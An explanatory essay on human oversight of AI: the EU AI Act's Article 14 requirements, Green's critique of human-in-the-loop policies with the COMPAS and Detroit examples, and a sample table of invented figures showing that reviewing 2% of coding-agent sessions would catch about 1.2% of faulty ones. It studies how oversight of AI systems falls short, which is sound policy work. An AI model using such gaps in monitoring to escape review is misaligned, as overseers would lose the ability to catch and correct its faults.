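The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These include systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

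These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2, 2026. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and in August 2028 for systems under Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

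Article 14 doesn't set a hit rate or specify how to measure one. For remote biometric identification, it requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This fits the evidence that second readers find more when they don't know the first verdict, although both people can still make the same mistake. National or EU law can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases if it would be disproportionate.

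Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about bias caused by a system's design and the context in which people use it.

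Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people can't reliably provide the human oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also make things worse, because having a human in the loop makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the person operating it rather than on those who chose or built it.

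One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that produces risk scores for defendants. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

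In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the human investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system.

This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to some of the rules Green surveyed, because Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements. A regulator might also read "effectively" as requiring evidence that the oversight works. But a company could teach its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and assign someone to watch without finding out whether that person would notice a fault. The criticism applies more strongly to the internals of large models, where even experts have no agreed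 way to check a readout.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the proposed oversight in a laboratory, ideally with laypeople first and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish the results, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring after adoption. He doesn't think better oversight would solve every problem, since a system that violates people's rights would still do so under competent oversight.

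### What a scheme should state in advance

Before anyone relies on a scheme, its operator should state what readers see, how much they read, their measured hit and false alarm rates, and who acts on a report. The table uses invented figures to show how a company might do this for coding agents.

| | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| What readers see | "Full transparency" | The action log and all changed files, but no readouts from inside the model |
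| How much they read | "Regular review" | A random 2% of sessions, at 20 minutes each |
| How well they read | "Trained experts" | 62% of planted faults caught and 4% of sound sessions wrongly flagged, measured on the current model |
| Who acts | "A human in the loop" | The reader can suspend the agent, and an engineer investigates within an hour |

Anyone can use the third column to work out what the scheme achieves. If the planted faults resemble the real ones, readers will catch

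0.02 × 0.62 ≈ 1.2%

of the faulty sessions, or about one in 80. The company can use this scheme to estimate how common faults are, but it plainly needs something else to stop them.

The two rates should come with a date and a breakdown by type of fault, since a new version of the model may fail in ways the planted faults don't represent.

A scheme that names who acts has to specify more than a job title. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when intervention is needed, self-control (which a badly tired person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The overseer also has to be able to intervene in time. A reader who can suspend an agent on Friday can't take back a payment it made on Tuesday, so a scheme meant to prevent such payments needs a person or a hard technical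 limit that can block them before they go through.
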